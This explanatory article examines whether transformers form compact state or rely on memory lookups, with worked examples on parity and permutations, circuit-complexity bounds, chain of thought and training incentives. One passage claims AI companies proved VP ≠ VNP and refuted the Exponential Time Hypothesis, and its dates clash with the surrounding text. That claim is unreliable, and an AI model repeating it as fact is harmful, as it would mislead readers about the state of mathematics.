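# Do transformers learn compact state or memory-based shortcuts, and does this explain their out-of-distribution failures?

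## Compact state, lookup from memory and the meanings of "shortcut"

Transformers are the neural networks behind nearly all current large language models. A transformer reads a sequence, such as a text, a program or a list of chess moves, and predicts what comes next. It keeps a record of every earlier element and can use any part of that record at any time. Recurrent networks, an older family, instead keep a single state of fixed size and update it with each new element. Some researchers think that access to the full record lets a transformer fit its training data by looking things up only when it has to make a prediction, without ever forming a short summary of the current situation. They think the methods it learns this way may fail on inputs that are longer than the training examples or that combine familiar parts in new ways.

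### How a transformer uses its past

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words, parts of words or single symbols, and turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers). A transformer passes these vectors through a stack of layers. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design with stacks of six layers, while Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta, has 80. Each layer mixes information between positions through self-attention, then transforms the vector at each position separately with a small feed-forward network.

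Self-attention works like a table lookup that allows partial matches. The layer computes a query, a key and a value vector from the vector at each position. To produce its output at position t, it takes the dot product of the query at t with the key at every position up to and including t, scales the results, and converts them into positive weights that add up to one. The output is the weighted sum of the values at those positions. If one key matches the query far better than the others, the output is almost a copy of that position's value. If all keys match equally well, the output is the plain average of the values. Because such a sum ignores order, the network also receives a code for each position.

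While generating text, a transformer stores the keys and values of all past tokens in a KV cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (Singh, 2026) calculates the size of this cache for Llama-3-70B. Each of the model's 80 layers stores eight keys and eight values per token, each made up of 128 two-byte numbers, for a total of 327,680 bytes per token. A text of 128,000 tokens therefore needs about 42 gigabytes. Some designs cut the memory per token to a fifth of that, but the cache still grows in proportion to the length of the text.

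A recurrent network keeps a fixed-size hidden state instead of a growing store. At each step it computes the new state, h_t, from the previous one, h_(t-1), and the current input. This makes training slower, because the network has to process each sequence one token at a time, whereas an attention layer handles all positions at once. Vaswani and colleagues gave this as a main reason to drop recurrence. Recurrence has since partly returned. Linear recurrent models such as Mamba and Gated DeltaNet update a fixed-size state with a linear, input-dependent rule, and hybrid models such as Nemotron-H and Kimi K3 mix recurrent layers with attention layers. The hybrids include attention because, as *Transformer-FSQ* (2026) points out, a fixed-size state does not keep arbitrary past tokens individually retrievable.

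Transformers have a state, as RNNs do, but theirs is not compact. Oren, Hassid and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers are Multi-State RNNs*, rewrote the transformer's equations in recurrent form. Each step takes the stored keys and values, appends one entry and computes an output, so the store is a recurrent state that grows by one entry per token, whereas a standard RNN's state has a fixed size.

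Oren and colleagues also capped the size of the store, dropping the entry with the lowest attention weight at each step once it was full. Three families of models, given whole books in chunks of 4,096 tokens, predicted the text almost as well with a store one eighth of the full size as with the complete one. Answering questions about research papers required about half the full size. Much of the store therefore seems dispensable for ordinary text. This doesn't show that the models summarise, since the surviving entries still belong to particular past tokens, and a cap that works at one length may not work at ten times that length.

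### State, update rule and belief state

A compact state is a summary of the past whose size does not grow with the input and which suffices to predict what follows. An update rule is one fixed function that turns the old state and the new input into the new state:

s_t = f(s_(t-1), x_t)

State tracking is the task of working out the current situation after a sequence of changes. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) illustrates its degrees of difficulty with variables in a computer program. If a program sets x to 4 and never changes it, finding x takes a single lookup. If the program may overwrite x, the lookup has to find the latest assignment. If it adds 3 to x, the current value may appear nowhere in the text and has to be computed. If it swaps x and y, finding the value of either variable requires the earlier history of the other. With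 each successive case, retrieval alone is less adequate and a running record of the current values is more useful.

Often an agent can see only part of its situation, and the best available summary is a set of probabilities. This is the original sense of "belief state", which Kaelbling and colleagues (*Artificial Intelligence*, 1998) illustrated with an agent in a row of four cells. The third cell is the goal and the other three look identical. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way, and if a wall blocks the move, the agent stays where it is. The agent is equally likely to start in any of the three ordinary cells. After it moves east and does not see the goal, the probabilities for cells 1, 2 and 4 are 0.100, 0.450 and 0.450. After it moves east again and still does not see the goal, they are 0.100, 0.164 and 0.736. The second calculation requires only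 the three probabilities from the first, the move and the observation, and no further detail of the history could improve the estimate.

For sequence models, the definition refers only to tokens, not to a hidden world. Hu, Ahn and colleagues (2024), in *The Belief State Transformer*, call a vector a belief state for a partial sequence if some procedure can use that vector alone to sample the rest of the sequence with the correct probabilities. The full history trivially meets this condition, so the definition excludes little unless the size of the state is also limited.

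Some tasks have no compact state. In *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling*, Zhou (2026) considers a model that reads a list of paired symbols and must then give the partner of any one of them. Storing n pairs takes at least n·log2(V) bits, where V is the number of symbols in the vocabulary. With 2^20 (1,048,576) symbols, that is 20 bits per pair, so a million pairs need at least 20 million bits. Zhou proves that a model whose state and work per token both stay fixed can recall only a limited number of pairs, however long the sequence. Looking back at the list is therefore the right way for a transformer to do this task, and the lack of a compact state is a fault only on tasks that have one.

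### Parity, worked two ways

Parity is the smallest example of a task with a compact state. The input is a string of zeros and ones, and the answer is 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 if it is even. For example, the string 1 0 1 1 0 1 has four ones, so the answer is 0.

One way to compute the parity of a bit string is to keep a single bit, start it at 0 and flip it at each 1. Another is to count all the ones up to the current position and take the remainder after division by 2.

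| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Running bit | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Count of ones | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Count modulo 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The running bit and the count modulo 2 always agree, but they require a network to learn different things. The flipping rule has four cases, one for each combination of old bit and new symbol, and all four appear within the first few symbols of almost any training set. The counting method suits a transformer well, because an attention layer with equal weights averages over all positions, and the average together with the position gives the count. But the feed-forward network then has to convert the count into a remainder. Unless it contains some periodic function, it has to learn whether each count is odd or even separately, and the training data doesn't determine its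 output for a count that never occurred.

In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022), Liu, Ash and colleagues tested whether trained transformers fail in this way. They trained models on 40-symbol strings in which each symbol had a probability of one half of being a 1. The number of 1s in such a string is usually close to 20, and only about seven strings in ten million contain 35 or more. They then tested the models on strings of the same length, with the probability of a 1 set anywhere from 0.05 to 0.95. The transformer's accuracy fell sharply as that probability moved away from one half, and it was lower on counts that were rare in training. An LSTM, a standard recurrent network, made no errors at any setting.

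The transformer's behaviour matches the counting method well, but not perfectly. Counting alone doesn't explain why the transformer did worse on low counts than on high ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that it had also learned to associate counts with positions. In training, a small count usually occurs near the start of a string, but in the test it could occur at the end. Training with randomly shifted position codes considerably improved accuracy on low counts, which supports their explanation. These are still inferences from behaviour, and other internal methods could produce similar errors.

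### What "shortcut" means

Much of the argument about transformers turns on the word "shortcut", and different authors mean different things by it.

In the older and wider usage, a shortcut is statistical, meaning that it relies on a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but not in general. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network learned to use position, so it did well on new pictures with the same layout but no better than chance once the layout changed. They also describe a system for detecting pneumonia in X-rays that had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and did well because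 some hospitals had more pneumonia than others. Under their definition, a shortcut must succeed on new data from the same source as the training data and fail on data that differ in some systematic way.

Liu and colleagues use the word for something else, a parallel shortcut. This is an exact or near-exact computation of a step-by-step process in far fewer layers than the process has steps, and nothing in the definition implies error. Parity again gives an example. Read each 1 as "flip" and each 0 as "keep", so that 1 0 1 1 0 1 becomes flip, keep, flip, flip, keep, flip. Combine neighbours in pairs: flip and keep make flip, flip and flip make keep, keep and flip make flip. Combine the first two of these results and the outcome is flip; combine that with the last and the outcome is keep. The starting bit, 0, stays 0. Six steps have taken three rounds, and a string of a thousand symbols would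 take ten. This procedure, an associative scan, never forms a count, and it gives the right answer for every string that its rounds can cover. (How few layers can suffice for a given task is a matter for proofs about depth.)

A memory-based shortcut answers by looking up and combining past tokens when the question arrives, without having kept a running state. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) contrasts a transformer, which retains its whole history and often puts off selecting the relevant parts until it has to produce an answer, with a recurrent network, which filters information as it arrives. In the paper's example, Gemini 3, a Google model since superseded, was to think of a number between 1 and 100 and reply "higher" or "lower" to guesses. The fast version replied "lower" to 60, "lower" to 41 and then "higher" to 70, which is impossible for any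 number. A player could get through this game without choosing a number, by rereading the earlier replies and staying consistent with them, so the error shows a failure of lookup as much as a lack of state. In another run, a version that reasons in writing before it replies wrote down 42 as its number, then answered "lower" when the guess was 42. Anecdotes like these are poor evidence about which mechanism failed.

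The meanings overlap, which is probably why they are easy to confuse. Counting the ones is a parallel shortcut, because one layer replaces forty steps. It is also memory-based, because it goes back to the raw symbols at every position. It becomes a statistical shortcut if the network has learned the remainders only for familiar counts. Liu and colleagues also note that a parallel shortcut can behave like a statistical one when training has only partly completed it. But the associative scan is a parallel shortcut and not a statistical one, because it is exact, and looking up a variable that never changes is a use of memory that there is no reason to train away.

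### Three ways in which test data can differ

Data are out-of-distribution when they differ from the training data in a stated way, and for sequence models three differences come up constantly.

Out-of-distribution inputs may be longer than the training sequences. *Extrapolation by Association* (2025) defines length generalization as extrapolating to these longer sequences. The inputs may also keep the same length but change the frequencies, as in the parity test with more or fewer ones, or they may combine known parts in new ways. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) train models on some sequences of simple functions, such as sorting a string or keeping only its vowels, and test them on sequences absent from training. For example, a model might be trained on "sort, then shift each letter forward by one" and tested on "shift,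 then sort".

Keeping these apart takes care. A parity string of 80 random symbols is longer than one of 40, but it also has position codes that the network never received in training and contains about 40 ones, a total that a 40-symbol string reaches only if every symbol is a 1. Any of these differences could cause an error. A test item with a new combination of functions may also require only a mapping from input to output that the model has already learned. Pruthi and colleagues point out that two different sequences of functions can amount to the same function. For many strings, for example, shifting and sorting give the same result in either order.

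### The hypothesis as three claims

Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) state the hypothesis most fully in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*. They propose that transformers have a memory that grows with the sequence and can look up past tokens at any step, that transformers therefore have no built-in incentive to compress the past into compact states with consistent update rules, and that as a result they often learn solutions that generalize poorly. Any of these three claims could be true without the others.

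The first claim, that transformers do not form compact states, is an empirical one about trained networks, and there is evidence against its general form. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) reports that, in transformers trained on sequences from a hidden random process, a linear map recovers the correct belief states from the internal activations. Having a belief state at every position does not imply having an update rule, because a transformer might compute each s_t afresh from all the tokens up to t and never use s_(t-1). Testing the claim therefore requires checking both whether the network represents a compact state and how it computes that state.

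The second claim is that the architecture is the reason, but the training objective could be the reason instead. Hu and colleagues prove that perfect next-token prediction does not by itself guarantee a belief state. Teoh and colleagues propose a remedy that changes only the objective. If it works, transformers can form compact states, and the strongest remaining criticism of the architecture is that it does not force them to. Separating the two explanations requires comparisons that change either the architecture or the objective and hold the other fixed.

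The third claim is that the lack of a compact state causes the out-of-distribution failures. Finding both in the same network does not show that one causes the other. In the parity experiment, the position codes are another possible cause, and Pruthi and colleagues trace much of the variation in tests of new combinations to how experimenters divide the data, regardless of the model. A network could also have a good compact state and fail because its later layers decode it incorrectly on unfamiliar inputs. The most direct test would change whether a network keeps a compact state, while holding the data and position codes fixed, and check whether the errors go away.

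## What transformers of limited depth can and cannot compute

A transformer might lack a compact state because training never produces one, or because no setting of its weights could implement one. For well-defined tasks, mathematical proofs can establish whether such weights exist. They show that a transformer that updates a state one step at a time soon runs out of layers, but that many tasks have exact solutions that need far fewer layers than steps.

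### Why step-by-step tracking runs out of layers

Within one pass through a transformer, information moves only from earlier positions to later ones and from lower layers to higher ones. Mozer and colleagues derive a limit on state tracking from this. Suppose layer 5 at position 10 holds the state s_10. The network cannot compute the next state, s_11 = f(s_10, x_11), where x_11 is the eleventh input, below layer 6, nor s_12 below layer 7, and so on. If every update takes one layer, a model with 80 layers, such as Llama-3-70B, can make at most 80 updates in one pass, while a long text may require thousands.

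A state that forms only in a deep layer is also hard to use at later positions. In one of Mozer and colleagues' examples, a man takes out his fishing pole and drives to the bank. Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older Google model, first recommended footwear for a river bank. When the user then asked about an ATM, it answered that the bank very probably had one. Their proposed explanation draws on experiments by Lepori and colleagues with Gemma2-9B, a small open model. At the word "bank", the lower layers held a mixture of the two meanings, and only deeper layers resolved it to the river. If that happens in layer 6, the first five layers at every later position cannot use the result. Newer models make this mistake much less often.

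A looped transformer runs the same layers several times, which adds depth but doesn't remove the limit, because it must still compute each state at a greater depth than the previous one. This argument applies only if the network computes every state from the one before it.

### Composing changes instead of states

Liu and colleagues avoid the limit by dropping that assumption. They use an associative scan, which works for other state changes as well as the flips and keeps of parity. Each input represents a function that maps every possible old state to a new one. Composing two consecutive functions gives another such function, and the way the functions are grouped doesn't affect the result.

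Take three objects in a row, A B C, and four rearrangements:

- a0 swaps the first two objects
- a1 swaps the last two
- a2 swaps the first two again
- a3 moves the last object to the front

Applied one at a time, the four updates turn the row A B C into B A C, then B C A, then C B A, then A C B. The other way is to compute (a0 a1)(a2 a3), which takes two rounds. The first round combines each pair into a single move. Swapping the first two objects and then the last two, (a0 a1), moves the first object to the end. Swapping the first two and then moving the last to the front, (a2 a3), swaps the two ends. Both results hold for any row of three objects, so (a2 a3) can be worked out without knowing the order after a1. The second round combines the two moves. Moving the first object to the end turns A B C into B C A, and swapping the ends turns that into A C B, which matches the step-by-step answer.

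A transformer has to do this for every position at once. In the first round, each position combines its own change with the change one place back. In the second round, it combines that result with the result from two places back, then in the third with the result from four places back, and so on. After k rounds, each position covers the last 2^k changes. An attention head that puts nearly all its weight on one position can fetch the earlier result, and the feed-forward network can combine it with the current one.

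Liu and colleagues prove that a transformer can simulate any finite automaton (a system with a finite set of states and a fixed update rule) on inputs of length T with depth proportional to log T. The length of the vectors grows in proportion to the number of states, and the width of the feed-forward layers in proportion to its square. They limit width because a very shallow network could otherwise store the answer to every possible input, which would take 2^100 entries for strings of 100 binary symbols.

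A context of 128,000 tokens takes 17 rounds, which fit into 80 layers even with several layers per round. The depth argument therefore doesn't rule out this way of tracking a small finite state over a long text, although it does rule out another.

The construction also shows that a transformer can hold a compact state without updating it step by step. At the top layer, position t holds the correct s_t, but the network does not compute it from s_(t-1).

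A network with ten rounds can cover at most 1,024 changes, so the theorem supplies a different, deeper network for longer inputs. A recurrent network has no such limit. Even a transformer that performed the scan perfectly would therefore fail on long enough inputs, starting at a predictable length.

The other problem is the space needed to describe a change. With a handful of states, a change is a short table with one entry per state. But ten program variables with ten possible values each have 10^10 joint states, and no network could store tables that large. Some changes still have short descriptions, such as "swap x and y", which is the same whatever the values are. Others may not, and Mozer and colleagues acknowledge that a series of updates collapses into one simpler function only when the update rule has a suitable form.

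### Tasks that need only a fixed number of layers

Some tasks need fewer than log T layers. Parity needs only one layer at any length, if the feed-forward network can turn a count into a remainder. Liu and colleagues show that parity is not a rare exception. They use a theorem, proved by Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes in 1965, that every finite automaton breaks down into simple parts, roughly as a whole number breaks down into primes. The parts form a cascade, where each part reads only the input and the current states of the parts before it.

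An automaton is solvable if it breaks down into only counters modulo some number and memory cells that keep a value until something overwrites it. Attention handles both easily, computing a counter by summing over all positions and a memory cell by finding the most recent position that wrote to it.

Rearrangements of three objects show how a cascade works. If the places are numbered 0, 1 and 2, each rearrangement fills place j from old place r + j or r − j, counting modulo 3, where r is 0, 1 or 2. The three values of r and two signs give six combinations, one for each possible rearrangement. Swapping the first two objects is 1 − j, swapping the last two is 0 − j, and moving the last to the front is 2 + j.

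One counter counts the minus signs so far, modulo 2. The other adds up the values of r modulo 3, but subtracts r whenever the number of earlier minus signs is odd. For the four rearrangements above, r is 1, 0, 1 and 2, and the numbers of earlier minus signs are 0, 1, 2 and 3, so the total is 1 − 0 + 1 − 2 = 0. There are three minus signs, an odd number, so the overall rearrangement is 0 − j, which swaps the last two objects and turns A B C into A C B, as before. Each counter is a running sum, so the network needs one block of layers for the signs and another above it for r, whatever the length of the sequence.

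Liu and colleagues prove that every solvable automaton has a solution of this sort, whose depth grows at most in proportion to |Q|² log |Q|, where |Q| is the number of states, and does not depend on T. The width can grow exponentially with |Q|. Part of it also grows with T, because the feed-forward network has to store a table of the remainder for each possible count, unless the network contains a periodic function such as a sine. The solution with a table has the same limitation as the counting method for parity, because it is exact for every count in the table and undefined for counts beyond it.

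Self-attention sometimes needs fewer layers than the general method. For example, suppose an agent moves left or right on a line of n cells and stays put when it hits a wall. A transformer that can also take maxima can track the agent's position with two layers, for any n. It finds the last time the agent was at a wall and adds up the moves since then.

### Five objects and the limits of constant depth

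A cascade of counters can track rearrangements of four objects but not of five. Of the 120 rearrangements of five objects, the 60 that amount to an even number of swaps form a group, A5, which is not a counter and does not break down into anything smaller. The Krohn-Rhodes method therefore does not work for five objects. Ruling out all other methods requires results about circuits.

Complexity theorists describe parallel computation as a circuit, a loop-free network of simple gates. Its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, which is the time the circuit takes when all gates work in parallel. *The Lagrangian Brain* (2026) defines TC0 as the class of problems that threshold circuits can solve with constant depth and a number of gates polynomial in the input length. A threshold gate can read any number of inputs and outputs 1 if enough of them are 1. The paper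 defines NC1 as the class of problems solvable by circuits whose gates have only two inputs but whose depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length. Every problem in TC0 is also in NC1, and most theorists expect that NC1 contains problems outside TC0.

A transformer with a fixed number of layers resembles a threshold circuit, because each layer mainly computes weighted sums over many inputs. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that such a transformer can solve only problems in TC0 if its numbers have on the order of log n bits for an input of length n.

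David Barrington showed in the 1980s that finding the result of a sequence of rearrangements of five objects is among the hardest problems in NC1. His method computes the "and" of two bits, p and q, using two rearrangements, g and h, whose order matters. It performs g if p is 1, then h if q is 1, then undoes g if p is 1, then undoes h if q is 1. If either bit is 0, the objects end up in their original order. If both are 1, they end up in a new arrangement.

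A circuit feeds the output of one gate into the next, so the leftover rearrangement must work as g or h in another round. With five objects, g and h can be chosen so that this works for any number of rounds. With three objects, the leftover is at most a rotation, and rotations give the same result in either order, so the next round cancels completely. Each round multiplies the number of rearrangements by four, so a circuit of logarithmic depth becomes a sequence of only polynomial length.

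If a constant-depth threshold circuit could compute these products, it could therefore solve everything in NC1, and TC0 would equal NC1. Liu and colleagues' lower bound follows. Unless TC0 equals NC1, no transformer with logarithmic precision, depth independent of T and width polynomial in T can correctly track the state of any non-solvable automaton at all large T. *A First-Principles Theory of Slow Thinking and Active Perception* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for a function based on A5 with only five possible outputs, so the result does not depend on computing the full arrangement of the objects.

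By early November 2026 nobody had published a proof that TC0 and NC1 differ, so the lower bound for transformers still rests on a conjecture. Expert opinion has become a less reliable guide to such conjectures. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof on 23 November of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP that had been open since the late 1970s. Theorists expected that result, but the two companies had also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, another standard assumption of the field. The conjecture about TC0 and NC1 could soon be settled too, which would either make the transformer bound unconditional or remove its premise.

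On its own, the bound guarantees only that the network gets some long input wrong, which might be one input in a billion. For rearrangements, a randomization argument can rule out such rare failures. Suppose we insert a random rearrangement after each step and undo it as part of the next step. Every step now looks random, but undoing the last insertion at the end recovers the original answer. A network that was right on nearly all random sequences could then solve any sequence by taking the majority answer over several versions randomized this way. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) proves a conditional limit for A5 on the share of long random sequences that a network of any fixed depth and size can get right. The result needs a slightly stronger assumption, namely that every family of constant-depth circuits makes at least one error at every sufficiently large length.

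These bounds all concern input lengths that grow without limit, and none gives the length at which a particular network must start to fail. A hundred rearrangements of five objects can be composed in seven rounds, which a transformer of moderate depth can accommodate, so an error at that length must have an explanation other than TC0.

### Four levels of state tracking

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* further divides the solvable tasks into three levels. The unsolvable tasks form a fourth, and the four levels match the four kinds of variable assignment described earlier. Each level includes the ones above it in the table.

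| Level | Technical name | Program example | New building block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write once | r-trivial | let x = 4 | A switch that never resets |
| Overwrite | aperiodic | x = 4, later x = 2 | A cell holding the last value written |
| Self-increment | soluble | x = x + 3 | A counter modulo a prime |
| Swap | general finite | x, y = y, x | A group such as A5 |

"Soluble" is another word for solvable. "Aperiodic" means that repeating the same change eventually stops having an effect. For example, setting x to 2 a second time changes nothing, whereas repeatedly adding 3 modulo 7 cycles through the values forever.

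The paper uses a stricter standard than Liu and colleagues, who allow a different network for each input length. It counts a task as solved only if a single network is correct at every length. This makes the results more relevant to length generalization, but also very sensitive to numerical precision, as the placement of the different models shows.

| Model | Precision | Tasks it can express at every length |
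|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (softmax) transformer | Fixed | Write once |
| Ordinary transformer | Mixed | Some overwrite tasks, but not all |
| Ordinary transformer | Logarithmic | At most self-increment; exact extent unknown |
| Transformer with averaging hard attention | Logarithmic | Exactly self-increment |
| Gated DeltaNet, no negative eigenvalues | Fixed | All overwrite tasks and some self-increment tasks |
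| Gated DeltaNet, negative eigenvalues allowed | Fixed | All four levels |

The placements of the logarithmic-precision transformers assume that TC0 and NC1 differ.

Numerical precision matters because attention averages over the input. If one symbol in a million is a 1, the average is a millionth, and with a fixed number of bits, such averages round to zero once the input is long enough. A fixed-precision transformer can still check whether a particular symbol has occurred, which is enough for write-once tasks. It can also do a few overwrite tasks under some ways of adding rounded numbers. With mixed precision, the network keeps more digits only inside the attention sum. With logarithmic precision, the number of bits grows with the logarithm of the input length, which is enough to represent every position and every average exactly.

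Mixed precision corresponds to the class of tasks on which researchers expect transformers to generalize to longer inputs. According to the same paper, that class excludes some overwrite tasks. So for some tasks that look like simple lookups, a transformer might have no solution that works at all input lengths, even though these tasks are far easier than the five-object problem that most of the theory has focused on.

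Averaging hard attention is an idealization in which a head ignores every position except those with the best match and takes the plain average over these. For this model *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy* proves that logarithmic precision suffices for every solvable task. The main step is a counter modulo a prime p. The network counts separately how often each value r from 0 to p − 1 has occurred, which gives counts c_r that can't exceed the current position. It reduces each count modulo p and then combines them:

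total = Σ r · (c_r mod p), again modulo p

The construction uses eight layers at any input length and, unlike the counting method with a stored table of remainders, includes a general procedure for division. A transformer of this idealized type could compute parity for strings of any length without keeping a running bit, so memory-based shortcuts do not necessarily fail on longer inputs.

The update rule of Gated DeltaNet explains its own position. Its state is a matrix S, and at each step

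S_t = α_t (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) S_(t-1) + β_t k_t v_tᵀ

Here k_t is a key vector of length one, v_t is the value to store, α_t controls how much of the old state remains, and β_t sets the strength of the write. With β_t = 0 and α_t = 1, the state does not change. With β_t = 1, the rule overwrites whatever the matrix held under the key with the new value. The eigenvalues of the matrix in brackets are 1 and 1 − β_t, so they stay non-negative as long as β_t is at most 1.

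If β_t can be as large as 2, an eigenvalue can reach −1, and the update can reverse a direction instead of only shrinking it. For example, when k = (1, −1)/√2, β = 2 and v = 0, the matrix I − 2kkᵀ has zeros on the diagonal and ones elsewhere. Multiplying by it swaps the first two rows of the state, so a single update can swap two variables. The model can repeat this for as long as the input continues, because the number of sequential updates grows with the input while the number of layers stays fixed.

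A model without negative eigenvalues cannot perform a swap of this kind. Grazzi and colleagues proved that, if such a model computes exactly, it cannot decide whether a string contains an even number of symbols. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy* constructs one that can, by storing numbers as multiples of 1/25 so that rounding errors produce the required alternation. This construction may matter in practice, because networks of this type learned the self-increment tasks in the paper's experiments.

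Recurrence alone is therefore not enough to track state. Mozer and colleagues also note that the most popular form of recurrence cannot track state. The result of comparing transformers with recurrent networks can depend on the recurrent network's update rule.

### Chain of thought as a source of serial steps

A transformer can also get around the depth limit by writing down its intermediate states. After the four rearrangements above, it could write B A C, then B C A, then C B A and finally A C B. To write each state, it finds the previous arrangement and the next rearrangement and applies the update rule once. This takes the same few layers every time, because the model reads the written state back in as input at the first layer. If it writes one state per input, a transformer of fixed depth can simulate any finite automaton, including the one for S5, for as many steps as its context and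 precision allow.

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) that a transformer can simulate any finite automaton if it writes out a number of intermediate steps proportional to the length of the input. Li and colleagues proved in 2024 that written steps let a constant-depth transformer solve inherently serial problems that, under standard assumptions, it could not solve in one pass.

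When a model tracks state through a chain of thought, it does have a compact state and a step-by-step update rule, but the state is in the text, not in activations carried from one position to the next. This is slower, because a chain of thought needs a pass for each token it writes, whereas a shallow parallel solution handles all the inputs in one pass. Mozer and colleagues call chain of thought a cop-out for everyday inferences. People settle on the meaning of "bank" without spelling it out, and a model that could do the same internally would be more capable.

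### A solution can exist without training finding it

Every positive result so far shows that some choice of weights works. Liu and colleagues stress that this concerns only what a transformer can represent. The Krohn-Rhodes theorem doesn't give a practical method for finding the parts of an automaton, and some related problems are PSPACE-hard, which makes an efficient general method very unlikely. Even with only five states and two input symbols, there are 5^10 possible update rules, or nearly ten million. Gradient descent still found accurate shallow solutions in their experiments, at least for inputs like those in training, and the theory doesn't explain why.

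The negative results are stronger because no amount of data or change of training objective can produce weights that don't exist. But they apply to few of the observed failures. Parity, for example, has exact shallow solutions, so when a transformer fails on strings with unusually many ones, the cause must be what it learned or details such as its precision and position encodings.

Perfect training accuracy doesn't show which method a transformer has learned. Suppose one correctly computes the parity of every string of up to 100 symbols. It may be composing state changes in seven rounds, in which case it will work up to length 128. It may be counting the ones and looking up the remainder in a table that ends at 100, in which case it will fail on strings with more than 100 ones. Or it may have learned the eight-layer division procedure, which works at any length if numerical precision increases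 enough with length. All three methods give the same answers on the training examples, and the existence proofs give no reason to expect one over another.

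## Why training may not push a transformer towards a compact state

Training adjusts a transformer's weights to lower its loss, which is higher when the model gives the correct next token less probability. Two methods that predict every training token equally well have the same loss, so the loss alone cannot favour a compact state over a lookup. According to the incentive argument, a recurrent network still ends up with a running state because it has no other access to the past, while a transformer can do without one.

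### Storing on arrival and fetching later

Suppose every training sequence has five tokens. The first is A or B with equal probability, the next three are a neutral token n, and the last repeats the first. The only possible sequences are A n n n A and B n n n B. A perfect predictor has a loss of one bit on the first token and zero on the others.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
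| Input | A | n | n | n |
| Correct next token | n | n | n | A |
| A recurrent state must hold | A | A | A | A |
| A transformer's final-layer vector must hold | "n is next" | "n is next" | "n is next" | A |

The recurrent network has to write the A into its state immediately, because at the next step it receives only that state and an n. If its states after A and after B ever became identical, they would stay identical, since the later inputs are the same, and the network would have to guess the last token. Training therefore penalises losing this information at any position, even where the next token is easy to predict.

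In a transformer, an attention head at position 4 can look up position 1 and copy the letter. The final-layer vectors at positions 1 to 3 only have to predict n. Attention in the top layer takes its keys and values from the layer below, so each of these vectors affects only the prediction of the next token, and an error on the last token produces no gradient for them. Some lower layer at position 1 does have to hold the letter, but the input embedding already puts it there.

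Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026), in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, call the recurrent network's tendency to update its state immediately an "induction bias", after the induction step in a mathematical proof. They define it by

p(x_(t+1) | x_1, …, x_t, h_t) = p(x_(t+1) | h_t)

where h_t is the hidden state after t tokens. Once h_t is known, the past tokens add nothing to the prediction of the next one.

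Taken literally, the equation is too weak to distinguish the transformer in the example from the recurrent network. If h_t is the final-layer vector, the transformer satisfies the equation at every position. At position 2, for example, that vector predicts n, and knowing that the sequence began with A wouldn't change the prediction. The two networks differ in how they compute h_(t+1). The recurrent network uses only h_t and the new token, so h_t must carry all the information from earlier tokens that later predictions need. The equation has to be read together with this dependence, which Ebrahimi and colleagues explain in their text.

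### A perfect predictor without a belief state

Hu and colleagues use an even shorter example to prove that perfect next-token prediction does not guarantee a belief state. Their data consist of two equally likely sequences, ACA and BCB. An encoder F turns each partial sequence into a vector, and an output head T turns the vector into next-token probabilities. Their Theorem 3 states that there are data and a predictor for which

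T(F(x_1, …, x_t)) = P(x_(t+1) | x_1, …, x_t)

holds at every step, although the vector F(x_1, …, x_t) is not always a belief state. This is the predictor they construct:

| Tokens so far | Vector F | Prediction T |
|---|---|---|
| none | (−1, −1) | A or B, equally likely |
| A | (−1, 1) | C |
| B | (−1, 1) | C |
| A C | (1, −1) | A |
| B C | (1, 1) | B |

Although the predictions are perfect, the vectors after A and after B are the same, so nothing that uses only this vector can continue A with CA and B with CB.

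A recurrent network cannot implement this table because it would compute F(AC) as f(F(A), C) and F(BC) as f(F(B), C), which are equal whenever F(A) and F(B) are. A transformer can implement it because it computes the vector after AC from lower-layer records of both tokens.

Training a transformer to predict several tokens ahead doesn't guarantee that it learns a compact state either. Hu and colleagues show this in their Theorem 4 with the sequences DAA, DBB, SAB and SBA, where D means that the next two letters match and S that they differ. After either D or S, each of the next two positions is equally likely to be A or B, so a model that predicts the two positions separately can use one vector for both D and S. It needs the distinction only once the next letter is in the input, and it can then attend back to the D or S. Teoh and colleagues fix this by also training the model to predict the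 next vector from the current vector and the next token.

### What the argument leaves open

Theorem 3 shows that one bad encoder exists. For the same data, an encoder that gave A and B different vectors, both decoded as C, would have a belief state at every step and predict just as well, so the loss does not favour either encoder. In a real transformer, some trace of the letter probably remains at position 1 by default, because each layer adds its output to the vector it receives, and a vector of several thousand numbers has room for both. A trace is less likely at the neutral positions, because an attention head would first have to copy information about the letter there.

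Training data can also force a transformer to represent the state. If the model had to output the parity of the string so far after every symbol, its final-layer vector at every position would have to contain the current parity bit, which is the whole state for this task. More generally, a perfect predictor must represent two histories differently if they lead to different probabilities for the next token, but it may represent them identically if they differ only in how they affect later tokens. The pressure on a language model to represent the state therefore depends on how often the state affects the next token in its training text.

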